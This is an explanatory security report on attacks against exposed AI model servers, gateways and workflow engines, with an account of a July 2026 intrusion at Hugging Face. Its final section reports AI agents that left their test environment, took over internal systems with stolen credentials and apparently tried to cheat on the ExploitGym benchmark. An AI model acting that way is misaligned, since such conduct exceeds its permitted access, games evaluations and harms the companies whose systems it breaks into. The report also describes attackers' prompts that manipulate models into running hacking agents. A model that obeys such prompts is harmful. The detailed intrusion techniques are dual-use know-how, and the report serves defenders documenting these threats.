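Reading the list was the most widespread method, which makes sense because it takes one request and uses no computing power. A few machines again sent much of the traffic. One address sent "Hi" to each of eight Ollama models 2,619 times, for a total of 20,952 requests. Another sent about 23,000 greetings to 31 models on the LiteLLM decoy while trying 40 different keys, including the default placeholder that some owners never change. If Zenity counted both among the greetings, these two addresses sent nearly three-quarters of them.

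Zenity considers the activity a malicious campaign, partly because security services had already flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses. Such flags are a poor test of malice, since heavy scanning can get a researcher's address flagged too. They also miss real abuse. In another report, Zenity Labs describes three operators who used its decoys to run, or prepare to run, hacking tools, and the same services had flagged none of their addresses.

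### How a harmless question identifies a model

GreyNoise published the most common messages from its second campaign. "Hi" appeared 32,716 times and "How many states are there in the United States?" 27,778 times. A longer version, which also asked for today's date and the model's name, appeared 17,979 times. Another 2,024 messages asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and 8,073 were empty. None of these messages would look suspicious in a chat log, and the sender can learn something different from each question.

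A greeting shows whether a server responds. On a gateway, where every request names a model, it can also show which providers' accounts work. A fluent reply to a request for GPT-4o probably means the gateway has a working OpenAI account, since a gateway without one usually returns an error.

The question about states has a well-known answer, so a script can check the reply and filter out error pages and decoys that return the same text to everybody. Models also phrase the answer differently; one may return only the number, while another adds a sentence about the District of Columbia. A searcher who has collected replies from known models can compare them with the new one.

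The date is useful because a language model has no clock. Unless other software supplies the date, the one the model gives tends to fall near the end of the period its training data covers, which helps separate older models from newer ones. A correct date suggests that the server's software adds information to each request or gives the model tools.

The strawberry question tests whether a model can count the r's in the word. Models process text in tokens, which are often longer than a letter, and many older models answered two instead of three. Asking a model for its name is the least reliable test, because a system prompt can assign it any name and some models have learned other models' names from training data.

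A few questions together can be strong evidence of which model a server is running, even if each is weak. Suppose a server lists an expensive model, and a searcher thinks it equally likely that a small model is running under that name. If the expensive model solves a certain kind of puzzle 90% of the time and the small one 30%, a correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of the expensive model by 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3. After correct answers to four unrelated puzzles, the odds are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81 to 1. A wrong answer divides the odds by seven, because the small model fails 70% of the time and the expensive one 10%. The percentages are invented, but the calculation shows why a searcher needs only a handful of messages per server.

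Searchers use the same method to detect decoys. In the experiment Kaspersky describes, a program using the name LLM-Scanner visited from seven cloud providers in eight countries. By the third week, its makers had added simple abstract questions to tell a live model from saved answers. More careful searchers will therefore tend to leave decoys that don't run a real model.

### How many servers are open

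Published counts of open Ollama servers differ by a factor of more than twenty, mainly because researchers count different things.

SentinelLABS and Censys counted 175,108 hosts over 293 days, where a host is an internet address at which the scanners saw Ollama at least once. They saw 36% of the hosts only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the observations. Many home connections change address from time to time, so one machine can appear as several hosts. For example, 10,000 machines that each changed address every 17 days would produce about 172,000 hosts over the same period. This example is not an estimate of the real number, but it shows how a long study can reach a large total with a modest number of machines open at any moment.

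Cornelißen describes a study in which the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open servers in a scan on 10 November 2026. In February, LeakIX counted 12,269 servers that required no login. On 11 May, longform.social estimated the number at 25,000 to 30,000, using the Shodan and Censys databases.

Intruder, a security testing company, looked for servers by name instead of by address. It searched the public logs of website security certificates for names that suggest AI, such as those beginning with "ai" or "llm". The search found just over two million hosts with a million exposed services, according to The Hacker News' *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (2026). Intruder then queried about 5,200 Ollama servers, and about 1,600 (31%) answered. This method misses servers that have only a numerical address, so the 31% applies only to the servers on Intruder's list and can't be multiplied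 by another study's total.

| Total | What the researchers counted | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 175,108 | Addresses where Ollama appeared at least once | 293 days |
| 25,000 to 30,000 | Servers listed by two scanning services | 11 May 2026 |
| 12,269 | Servers that answered without a login | February 2026 |
| 7,675 | Open servers in a single scan | 10 November 2026 |
| About 1,600 | Servers that answered, from a list based on website names | Published May 2026 |

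The single scans suggest that an attacker could use several thousand to a few tens of thousands of servers today. The 175,108 figure is more useful as a measure of how many addresses had an open server at some point. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) gives a larger figure of over 300,000 servers, but this is an estimate of how many a software flaw is likely to affect.

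The totals are poor evidence of a trend. Rapid7's count in November was 37% lower than LeakIX's in February, but Censys found that exposed AI systems of all kinds grew by 63% in nine months, according to *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026). The country with the most servers also differs between studies. It is China in SentinelLABS's, the United States in LeakIX's and Germany in Rapid7's.

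### Traces of earlier visitors

Rapid7 also read the public list of models on each server. When a visitor adds a model to an Ollama server, the model's name appears in that list. Rapid7 found names that it took as signs of outside access on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (54.8%).

Cornelißen gives the number of servers with each kind of trace. The last column of the table adds an innocent explanation for each.

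| Trace in the list of models | Servers | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Marker names, some containing the server's own address | 3,091 | A security test that the owner ordered |
| Models loaded from a bare numerical address | 1,817 | The owner's private store of models |
| Models loaded through free tunnels or throwaway stores | 1,721 | A developer moving files between machines |
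| "gpt-4o", "gpt-4" and "claude-3-opus" together | 1,190 | Familiar names for a local model, so that other software works with it |
| Encoded paths to sensitive files | 55 | A security test that the owner ordered |

Marker names appear on 3,091 servers (40% of the total) and suggest outside access, because an owner would have little reason to create a model whose name contains a word like "beacon" and the server's own address. Commercial model names are much weaker evidence, since developers do rename local models for convenience. Excluding every server with those names would still leave at least 3,019 with one of the other traces.

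One automated scanner could have left all the markers, so they don't show that 3,091 separate break-ins took place. A researcher testing for open servers would also leave the same kind of trace as a criminal. The first campaign in GreyNoise's study also made servers load models from outside addresses, and researchers probably ran it.

Decoys could also inflate the share of marked servers, because a decoy that accepts new models will collect markers from every scanner that finds it. According to Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate*, Rapid7 itself warned that counts of exposed servers should leave out likely decoys. If 1,000 of the marked servers were decoys, for example, the share among the rest would fall to 48%.

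The encoded paths found on 55 servers are the clearest evidence of hostile intent. They pointed to password files, environment variables and AWS settings, and on ten servers to Ollama's private key. They resemble attempts to exploit Probllama, a flaw that lets an attacker write files on the server. Ollama's developers fixed it in 2024. Rapid7 didn't know which versions the servers were running and found no proof that any attempt had worked. Old versions are still common enough to make the attempts worthwhile. LeakIX estimated in February that about 1,000 of the 12,269 servers in its data had the flaw.

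Some of the markers dated from June and were still there in November, so those owners had apparently not looked at their list of models for five months. A clean list is weak evidence that nobody has altered the server, since a visitor can delete an entry after using it.

### What a visitor can change

A visitor who can leave a marker can also do more serious damage. They can save over an existing model, keeping its name but changing its standing instructions. Applications that use the name will then run the altered version. The model file can be the same size as before, and most of the model's answers may look normal.

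A flaw in NVIDIA's NemoClaw, software for running AI agents, shows how this could happen on a machine that its owner never meant to expose. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) explains that on Windows, NemoClaw overrode Ollama's default and made it accessible from outside the local machine. A malicious web page could then make the user's browser send requests to Ollama. Cross (2026), in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack*, adds that an attacker could rewrite the template that Ollama uses to turn each conversation into text for the model. Hidden instructions in the template would apply to every later conversation without being visible to the agent software. The security company Oasis found this attack path through research, so it is not evidence that attackers have used it.

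Adding a model can also expose data. The Hacker News describes a flaw in Ollama versions before 0.17.1 in which a malformed model file makes the server copy parts of its memory into the new model. That memory may contain API keys, system prompts and other people's conversations. The stranger can then send the model to another server with Ollama's ordinary copying function. Requiring a login would not remove the flaw, but it would stop strangers from reaching it. LeakIX makes the same point about any flaws that researchers have yet to find in Ollama.

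Some open servers also give strangers access to paid models. Rapid7 found that 79% of the open servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud service. If the owner is signed in, a stranger can use the owner's account through the server without exploiting any flaw. The number of accounts at risk is unknown because the list doesn't show whether the owner is signed in, and Rapid7 sent no requests to the models.

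### Reselling access to open servers

Some of the searching is commercial. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) describe a resale chain that their employer, Pillar Security, studied with a decoy over 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026.

The chain's operators first scan for servers, either through public services such as Shodan and Censys or with their own machines. On average, between two and eight hours after a scan, another machine tests the server. It tries placeholder keys, lists the models and checks the quality of the replies. A website then sells discounted access to more than 30 model providers. It is advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepts cryptocurrency and PayPal.

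The evidence for the testing stage is good, because two companies with separate decoys recorded the same machine doing much the same thing. One of the two addresses in GreyNoise's second campaign, which made 30,514 of GreyNoise's sessions, is the address that Cohen and Fogel connect to the resale site.

Cohen and Fogel's claim of "complete attribution" goes too far. They name the operator as "Hecker", an alias from a greeting on the site's administration page, but the greeting doesn't show who the administrator is. They also connect the site to another online service through shared name servers and email settings. Unrelated customers of a large provider can share name servers, so this is supporting evidence at best. The testing machine and the site are in the same block of 256 addresses, but that block belongs to a hosting company that tolerates abuse and probably has other abusive customers.

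The evidence doesn't include a sale traced to a particular open server. Cohen and Fogel don't report buying access and seeing the request arrive at their decoy. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* provides the closest evidence, from a separate decoy. After somebody added that decoy to a collection of "free" model servers, it received a real coding session from a person using an AI assistant, including the session's history, file listings and working folders. This shows that people share open servers with others, although nobody has connected that collection to the resale site. People who use such servers also take a risk, because whoever controls the server can read everything they send and alter what comes back.

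Cohen and Fogel report 35,000 sessions in 40 days and an average of 972 a day, but those figures give an average of 875. The higher average would fit 36 days. The total also combines sessions from three groups, and by late January 60% of the traffic belonged to a different campaign that was looking for servers that connect models to tools and data.

An ordinary Ollama server isn't worth much to someone who sells access to Claude or GPT. SentinelLABS found that the most common models had between 8 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the leading commercial models have. A reseller would gain more from a gateway that holds a company's paid keys. Google's analysts have seen criminals sell access to commercial models at discounts of up to 97%, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), which would cut a $200 monthly subscription to $6. A dishonest seller could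 still pass small models off as expensive ones, which is one possible explanation for the commercial names that Rapid7 found on 1,190 servers.

### Attack tools that run on other people's models

Other visitors want a model to direct their attacks. In March 2026, one of the three operators in Zenity's report sent an Ollama decoy a 140,000-character prompt containing the instructions for Strix, an AI agent that tests systems for weaknesses. The operator told the decoy to attack a French auction site. Another operator listed the decoy's models, then sent it descriptions of 150 hacking tools without naming a target. Sysdig reported a similar case in June, in which an attacker's tool used an open Ollama server for its reasoning.

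In the summer of 2026, a decoy that the security company Symantec had set up to look like an unprotected AI service received an automated agent's full instructions (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*). The instructions were to scan for new targets, break into websites, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. The agent could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. The request described about 74 tools, including some for scanning the whole internet and controlling a network of infected machines.

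The operators expected some models to refuse. Part of the prompt described reading keys and configuration files as normal development work. Another part cast the model as a companion devoted to the operator, who would take any refusal as a betrayal.

A day later, the model received a request from a different address to decode a command, which turned out to be a script for installing mining software, apparently written for camera servers. The decoy ran neither request, so Symantec has evidence of what the operators intended but not of how well the agent works. The decoy also logged more than 127,000 outside requests during the monitoring period, but most were searches for models, attempts to use stolen keys and probes for configuration files.

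Symantec could read the whole plan because the attacker's software has to send the instructions, the tool descriptions and the conversation so far with every request. The owner of a real server could read the same material by logging the full text of incoming requests.

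## Compromised gateways, retrieval platforms and workflow engines

Gateways, retrieval platforms and automation servers are more useful to an intruder than an open Ollama server, because they hold working keys to other systems. On 26 August 2026, Microsoft described three intrusions into such software, one each into LiteLLM (a model gateway), RAGFlow (a platform for retrieval-augmented generation) and Kestra (a workflow engine).

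The account relies on telemetry, so it describes the commands that ran on each machine in detail but includes little else. Microsoft doesn't name the victims, date the intrusions or say what anyone later did with the stolen keys.

### LiteLLM: from settings to database

LiteLLM gives applications a single way to call more than 100 model providers. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) reports that Wiz, a cloud security company, finds it in roughly a third of cloud environments. The gateway works with three kinds of key:

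- provider keys, which it sends to companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic along with each request;
- virtual keys, which it issues to the owner's teams and applications, often with a spending limit;
- a master key, which gives administrator rights over the gateway itself.

A thief with a virtual key can only call models through the gateway and within that key's limits. A provider key works from anywhere, so the gateway's limits and logs don't apply to it. Someone with the master key can issue new virtual keys and change the settings. The Hacker News (2026) points out that LiteLLM deliberately lets administrators start programs on the gateway's machine, so an intruder who becomes an administrator can effectively run code there.

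Microsoft has high confidence that the intruder got in through the gateway's exposed interface. It is less certain how, and says only that the evidence is consistent with the use of two known flaws. The first is in LiteLLM, which can connect models to outside tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). LiteLLM's feature for testing a new tool server before adding it would run any program named in the request. Only users with a valid key were supposed to reach this feature, but the second flaw, in a web framework LiteLLM uses called Starlette, could let someone without a valid key past that check in some configurations. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* adds that other researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that combine the two flaws.

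The intruder's commands ran from the gateway's process, with the gateway's access. A script first read the gateway's environment variables and kept those whose names contained words such as "key", "token", "password" or "master". These variables can include provider keys, the master key and the database connection string, which contains the database's address, user name and password. The script had three ways to send out its results, in case the machine lacked the program for one of them or a firewall blocked it.

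Another script used the connection string to log in to the gateway's PostgreSQL database, which the victim hosted on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The script installed a PostgreSQL client if the machine didn't have one. It then copied two tables, which listed the models the gateway served and the virtual keys it had issued. Microsoft says the records could also include provider addresses and provider keys.

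Logging in to the database was worthwhile because environment variables show only what the gateway received at startup. Administrators can add models later, and LiteLLM can store those in its database. The login would have been hard to spot in the database's logs because it came from the gateway's machine and used the gateway's password. A firewall rule that admitted only the gateway would not have stopped it.

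The intruder also prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency. The commands looked for rival miners, deleted their scheduled jobs and tuned the processor for mining. The intruder added a remote login key to a service account, gave malicious programs the names of ordinary Linux services and marked files to make them harder to delete. If the owner had replaced every model key but kept the machine, the intruder would still have had access to it.

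A gateway also carries every prompt and reply, so whoever controls it has a way to reach the software that uses it. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes a demonstration in which researchers took over a gateway from an ordinary low-privilege account and inserted tool calls into the replies it passed to coding agents. The Hacker News reports that a developer only had to type "hello" for the attacker to gain control of the developer's computer. Nothing in Microsoft's account suggests that the intruder it describes tried this.

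### RAGFlow: keys captured as users entered them

RAGFlow processes an organisation's documents and gives relevant passages to a language model. Each tenant (a team or customer with its own space on the server) can choose its own model providers, so the RAGFlow process handles provider keys whenever someone adds or changes a model.

The earliest sign of trouble was a probe that made the server fetch an address supplied by an outsider. The server connected to Burp Collaborator, a service that security testers use to record such visits. Microsoft saw no other program start at that point. Visitors to GreyNoise's Ollama decoys had tested servers the same way. Several days after the probe, somebody was running code inside RAGFlow's container, a package that keeps a program and its files apart from the rest of the machine.

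Microsoft has high confidence that the intruder came in through the exposed RAGFlow application, but low confidence about "which specific vulnerability, if any" let the code run. It lists four published flaws that could have let it run, and another that might have helped the intruder get an account. All four would have run the code within RAGFlow's own process, so telemetry from the machine couldn't distinguish between them. A defender therefore can't conclude that a RAGFlow server is safe by checking for one patch.

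It is also uncertain whether the same person sent the probe and the later code. The probe used scanning infrastructure that Microsoft connects to attacks on several AI workloads, while the stolen keys went to a separate server. One group could have used both, or one group could have scanned and another bought or received the results, as in the resale chain that Pillar Security described.

The code ran as an automated sequence:

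1. It looked in the usual places for RAGFlow's files and found the part of the program that saves a tenant's model settings.
2. It wrote a hidden file containing an altered version of that step.
3. It changed RAGFlow's startup code so that the program loaded the hidden file every time it started.
4. It left a marker on the machine to record that the installation had finished.

After that, whenever a user saved a provider key, the altered code sent the intruder the key, the provider and model names, and related address details. It then let RAGFlow save the settings as usual. If the sending failed, the code suppressed the error, so the user would have seen nothing odd.

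This method captures only keys that users enter after the installation, but those keys are almost certain to work, whereas old keys from a database may have expired. A company that suspects someone has stolen its provider key will normally cancel the key and enter a new one, and on this server that would have sent the new key to the intruder. The owner needed to rebuild RAGFlow from a clean copy before entering a new key. Restarting it might not have been enough, because a container keeps its altered files when it restarts.

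Microsoft found no miner and no interactive session in the RAGFlow case. The intruder wrote a remote login key inside the container, but whether the key was usable depends on how the owner had configured the container.

### Kestra: the secrets of neighbouring services

Kestra runs workflows, which are sequences of tasks such as copying yesterday's sales records and then retraining a forecasting model on them. Many of those tasks are scripts, so anyone who can create a workflow can run code without exploiting another vulnerability.

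The intruder probably got in through a fault in Kestra's login check. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-49869* (2026), the fault's entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, a stranger could create and run workflows without a password, and the workflows' code would run with full administrator rights inside Kestra's worker container. OSV's *CVE-2026-49869* (2026) gives a publication date of 26 June 2026 and a severity of 10 out of 10. Microsoft's description of the case expresses high confidence that the intruder probably used this fault, but its summary table lists the fault only as relevant context for an attack on the exposed Kestra interface.

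Once inside, the intruder turned to Docker, which ran the machine's containers. Programs can start, stop and inspect these containers through a control channel called the Docker socket. Owners sometimes give a workflow engine access to the socket so that it can run tasks in new containers. This owner had given Kestra access, so the intruder's commands could use the socket too.

The intruder requested details of the other containers on the machine. Docker's reply to such a request includes each container's environment variables, so the intruder could read any cloud keys, database passwords and API tokens in them without breaking into the other services. Those services' logs would not have recorded the requests, which went to Docker. The Docker socket also generally lets its user start a new container with access to the whole machine, although Microsoft doesn't report that this intruder did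 so.

The rest was mostly mining. The intruder downloaded a miner from its public release page, renamed it and connected it to a mining pool, which combines the work of many machines and divides the earnings. A later workflow task downloaded a script that collected more data and put the results in Kestra's store for small pieces of workflow data. This avoided leaving separate files on the disk and may have let the intruder collect the results through Kestra as ordinary traffic.

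### Default keys and a check that accepted any token

The intruders in the LiteLLM and Kestra cases probably used software flaws to get past a login, but on some gateways they wouldn't have needed a flaw. In February 2026, Wiz tested 3,074 LiteLLM servers on the public internet, and Expert Insights reports that 294 of them (9.6%) accepted the default master key. Of these, 191 required no key and would have accepted anything. The other 103 (3.4% of the total) did check the key, but their owners had kept the one printed in LiteLLM's public documentation.

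Attackers know about both mistakes. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* reports about 3,900 requests from 73 addresses to the administrator functions of its LiteLLM decoys. Some requests had no key, and others used a series of common placeholder keys. Expert Insights explains that in versions before 1.82.0, an attacker with the default key could take full control of the container with one request, because LiteLLM ran code that an administrator submitted as a custom safety filter.

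In August 2026, Wiz published 90 days of records from its own decoys, which imitated LiteLLM, Ollama and several programs for building AI agents. One of the attacks targeted a fault in LiteLLM's handling of tokens for tool servers. Some tool servers have their own logins, so the gateway must be able to pass on tokens that it doesn't recognise. Because a token that failed the gateway's check might be meant for a tool server, the faulty code gave the caller an empty user record instead of an error. An empty record had no restrictions, so an attacker could get in with any token, even a single letter.

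The fault gave access to the tool servers but not to the gateway's administrator functions. The possible harm depended on what the tools connected to, since an internal database or code repository could be more useful to an intruder than the models, while a weather service would be of no use. According to CyberExperts, the corrected version passes on a token only if the owner has configured the tool server to allow this, and otherwise refuses the request.

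The example request that Wiz prints doesn't fit this fault very well. In it, a caller uses a one-letter token to request the gateway's list of models, but the official description, NVD's *CVE-2026-59822 Detail*, covers only the address for tool servers. The request looks more like a search for gateways without a master key, which also accept any token. Wiz may have seen other requests that did use the fault. It dates the first attack on its decoys to 7 July.

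Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* describes a fault in another test feature, which checks whether a model's settings work. The caller could choose which server the gateway contacted and which environment variable's value it sent there as a key. Between 7 April and 1 June 2026, Zenity's decoys received 2,704 requests to send the master key to one of two outside servers. One automated tool was probably responsible, because all the requests carried the same browser label and each source address typically sent exactly 159 of them on a single day.

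In Zenity's tests, the requests worked only on gateways that had no master key or still had the default one, which the attacker had just used to log in. Zenity calls this the theft of master keys, but the attacker gained no new master key. The tests suggest that the attacker learned that the gateway would send out its settings, and could then request a provider key. The tool also labelled each request with the name of the variable requested, which would make little sense if its author meant to request only one.

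A smaller group of 14 requests tried to make the gateway contact the cloud provider's metadata service, which issues the credentials for the machine's cloud role.

The table gives the patch status of the main faults. The numbers beginning with CVE identify them in the public catalogue.

| Fault | Fixed in version | Evidence of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM: tool-server test runs any program (CVE-2026-42271) | 1.83.7 | Wiz's decoys |
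| LiteLLM: any token opens the tool servers (CVE-2026-59822) | 1.84.0 | Wiz's decoys |
| LiteLLM: connection test sends out settings | 1.83.14 or earlier | Zenity Labs' decoys |
| LiteLLM: ordinary accounts reach administrator functions (CVE-2026-35029) | 1.83.9 | Zenity Labs' decoys |
| Kestra: login bypass (CVE-2026-49869) | 1.0.45 and 1.3.21 | Probably Microsoft's Kestra case |
| RAGFlow: fault not established | Unknown | Microsoft's RAGFlow case |

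eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) advises owners to move to LiteLLM 1.84.0 or later, which covers all the LiteLLM faults in the table. Upgrading doesn't replace a default master key, however, and Expert Insights reports that LiteLLM was still shipping with one in September.

The dates also show the risk of waiting for official notices. LiteLLM's developers fixed the any-token fault in April, but it had no public catalogue entry until 8 July, the day after Wiz saw an attack on it. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, added it to its list of exploited flaws on 2 September. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that flaws in Kestra and Starlette joined the list the same day. An owner who installed new versions as they came out would have had the fix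 ten weeks before the attack Wiz saw. Owners can't rely on having that much time, because Expert Insights' *Attackers Exploit Enterprise AI Infrastructure To Launch Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports hundreds of attempts on another LiteLLM flaw on the day its patch appeared.

### An uncancelled master key

LiteLLM's own developers later lost control of their software through a leaked master key. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* summarises the project's analysis. On 27 May 2026, somebody on the project put a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to a server running an experimental platform for AI agents. The team noticed the leak and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.

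On 10 October, an attacker used it to enter the platform. The platform held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose code changes. The token belonged to the organisation's owner, and the team hadn't restricted its permissions, so it gave the attacker control of every LiteLLM repository. From there the attacker obtained tokens for two engineers, then used one to start a new release and the other to approve it.

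The result was LiteLLM 1.107.0, a malicious version that appeared on 21 October. LiteLLM acknowledges that its own release system built and signed the package, so a customer who checked the signature would have found it valid. It had about 49,000 downloads in less than two hours. Fewer organisations than that will have installed it, since automated build systems often download the same package many times.

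Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) explains that the malicious code ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if no program used LiteLLM. It collected cloud keys and saved browser logins, as such malware usually does, but it also searched for the login files of AI coding tools and for provider credentials in the gateway's database. According to The Vanguard USA, the attacker was already testing stolen AWS keys about four and a half hours after the malicious release to see which models the keys could call.

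LiteLLM initially suspected that the attacker had used a recently patched flaw, but the cause was simpler, and no software update would have prevented it.

### How much the attackers knew about AI software

Wiz describes some of what it saw as "AI-native post-exploitation", meaning that attackers used methods adapted to AI software after breaking in. Microsoft says that the intruders' programs were specific to each workload. The individual actions only partly match these descriptions.

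| Action | Where | Did it require knowledge of AI software? |
|---|---|---|
| Searching environment variables for keys and passwords | LiteLLM case | Very little |
| Copying the tables of models and virtual keys | LiteLLM case | Yes, of LiteLLM's database |
| Altering the code that saves provider keys | RAGFlow case | Yes, of RAGFlow's code |
| Reading other containers' settings through Docker | Kestra case | No |
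| Installing miners | LiteLLM and Kestra cases, Wiz's decoys | No |
| Faking a tool server's reply | Wiz's decoys | Yes, of MCP |
| Looking up the master key by its name in the code | Wiz's decoys | Yes, of LiteLLM's code |
| Asking a model for its name | Wiz's decoys | Very little |

The Kestra intrusion does not support the claim. Every step after the login would have been the same if the company had used Kestra to process invoices. Intruders routinely read neighbouring containers' settings and install a miner on any server that exposes Docker.

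The RAGFlow attack is the best evidence that intruders deliberately look for provider keys. Whoever wrote the attack code had to know where RAGFlow saves those keys and how to alter the process without breaking it. The code also searched several possible locations for the program, so it was probably written for RAGFlow servers in general. The intruder didn't install a miner, and the keys were apparently the main target.

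The LiteLLM intruder used both general and specialised methods. Any competent intruder would have searched the environment variables and tried the database password. Choosing those two tables required some knowledge of LiteLLM, but an intruder without it could have listed the tables and guessed from their names. That knowledge was therefore only a shortcut, and hiding or renaming the tables would have helped a defender very little.

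In Wiz's study, attackers on the LiteLLM decoys looked for the master key under the exact name that LiteLLM's code uses. Wiz says they extracted it from the running program's memory, but the command it prints would probably have failed. The command starts a separate copy of Python, which loads LiteLLM's code again and can't read the running gateway's memory. The new copy normally has no master key until it has read the gateway's settings. Whoever wrote the command knew the code well enough to find the right name, but may never have tested the command on a real gateway.

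The attack on the tool-server test showed better knowledge. The program that LiteLLM started downloaded a miner, then sent back the reply a genuine tool server would give, so the test appeared to succeed. It also deleted its files, leaving the miner running in memory.

On LiteLLM gateways with the default master key, attackers asked the model to reply with only its name. Wiz thinks this helped them decide whether to steal the provider key, use the models at the owner's expense or move on. That would make sense for a reseller, but strangers asked ordinary Ollama servers the same question. The answer is also unreliable, and an attacker who knew LiteLLM well could have used the master key to look up the model in the gateway's settings instead.

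Wiz also reports attacks on agent software in which the attacker hid a command in a prompt, hoping the agent would run it. The command contacted an outside server, so the attacker could tell that it had worked without seeing the agent's answer. This method would be specific to AI agents, but Wiz didn't capture any of the prompts and inferred them from the programs that ran afterwards. One target, Node-RED, is a general automation tool with its own way of running commands, so the attacker may have used that instead of a prompt.

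An attacker may lack specialised knowledge even when the attack clearly required it. Wiz concedes that the knowledge may belong to whoever designed the tool. LiteLLM and RAGFlow are open source, so anyone can read their code, and a language model can quickly find the relevant function. Microsoft noticed some of the same signs of model-written code that Sysdig had found in the November 2025 intrusion, but drew no conclusion about who or what wrote the programs.

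ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* reports that researchers at the security company Check Point studied two LiteLLM flaws and found missing permission checks and other errors that developers have long known how to prevent. Most of these errors are familiar from attacks on websites.

Some intruders don't notice the AI software. KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* describes one who guessed the remote login to a cloud machine running LiteLLM, installed a miner and apparently left the gateway alone, even though it may have held keys worth far more than the machine's processor time. The LiteLLM intruder in Microsoft's account found the keys but prepared the machine for mining anyway. Mining uses so much processor time that an administrator is likely to investigate, and may then cancel the keys. An intruder who had chosen this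 gateway for its model access would have had good reason not to mine, so this one was more likely working through many servers and taking whatever each one offered.

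## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a public store of models and datasets

Hugging Face runs a large public store of machine learning models and datasets, where anyone can upload files. It also hosts Spaces, small web applications that often demonstrate a model. In July 2026, intruders spent about two and a half days in the company's internal systems, where they took over machines, collected credentials and gained the ability to change source code. OpenAI has confirmed that the intruders were its own AI agents, which had left an environment where it was testing them.

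That confirmation makes this a better case for studying automated discovery than the intrusions Sysdig described, where a model's role had to be inferred. The records are also unusually complete. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, explains that the agents worked from an outside server that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left unsecured. While fighting the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from this server and could compare what the agents had tried with what its own systems had recorded.

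Hugging Face published two accounts of the intrusion. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents had broken in. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July with a detailed timeline, and is the better source where the two differ.

### Why uploaded datasets are a risk

A dataset may be a table, a folder of images or a file in a specialised scientific format. Hugging Face has to open it to make it searchable or convert it to a common format. Programs called workers do this automatically, so a stranger can choose a file that a program inside the company's network will process.

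A dataset can also come with settings that tell the software where to find the dataset's parts and how to read them. In July, one fault let these settings point to files on the worker, which then returned the files' contents. A second fault let the settings run code on the worker. The disclosure of 16 July had described both faults as ways to run code.

Any service that converts strangers' videos or documents has much the same problem as AI platforms, which Hugging Face called "uniquely exposed" in their data processing in that disclosure. The damage depended more on what the worker could reach than on this exposure. Its environment variables contained secrets and tokens, and it could get the credentials of the machine's cloud role from the metadata service. Rapid7 recommends denying such workers broad cloud credentials and isolating them from surrounding systems, so that an intruder who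 takes over one gains little else.

### From one worker to the source code

Hugging Face runs its software on Kubernetes, a system that spreads containers over many machines. Each machine is a node, and a group of nodes under common management is a cluster. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises how the agents moved through it, with times in UTC:

1. They read the worker's environment variables, which gave them its secrets and tokens, and its source code.
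2. They got the node's credentials from the metadata service and used them to request tokens for other programs in the cluster.
3. By 19:53 on Saturday 11 July, they had started a container with access to the node's whole disk, which gave them full control of the node. They went on to run self-restarting programs on eleven nodes.
4. At 21:23 they used a key they had found along the way to join the node to the company's private network.
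5. At 22:43 they used a stolen credential that gave them administrator rights over several clusters.
6. On Sunday they joined the private network from their outside server as well, using a key meant for automated build jobs, and could reach 181 devices.

They also took over a GitHub application with permission to write to the company's code repositories, and used it to open a pull request (a proposed code change) to see how the automated build system would react.

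Most of these steps used valid credentials, so the receiving systems had little basis for refusing the requests. The credential used at 22:43 belonged to a connector that several clusters shared. A setup mistake had put the connector in the Kubernetes group with unlimited rights. The Lambda program in the November 2025 intrusion offered a similar indirect route.

The agents also found the key that the cluster used to sign identity tokens. With it, they could make valid tokens instead of stealing them. Cancelling the stolen tokens would not have stopped this, because the agents could keep signing new ones until the company replaced the key.

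The 181 devices are those the agents could reach over the private network, but many may have had logins that kept the agents out.

### What the agents wanted and what they reached

Hugging Face believes the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well an AI agent can find and exploit software flaws. The agents were taking the benchmark and apparently guessed that Hugging Face might store its datasets and reference solutions.

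One piece of evidence for this motive is that the agents' searches and other traces contained words related to the benchmark, according to Elastic, a company that sells security monitoring. OpenAI also describes the agents' actions as a by-product of trying to solve the test. The search terms are more useful evidence than either company's later explanation because the agents produced them during the intrusion.

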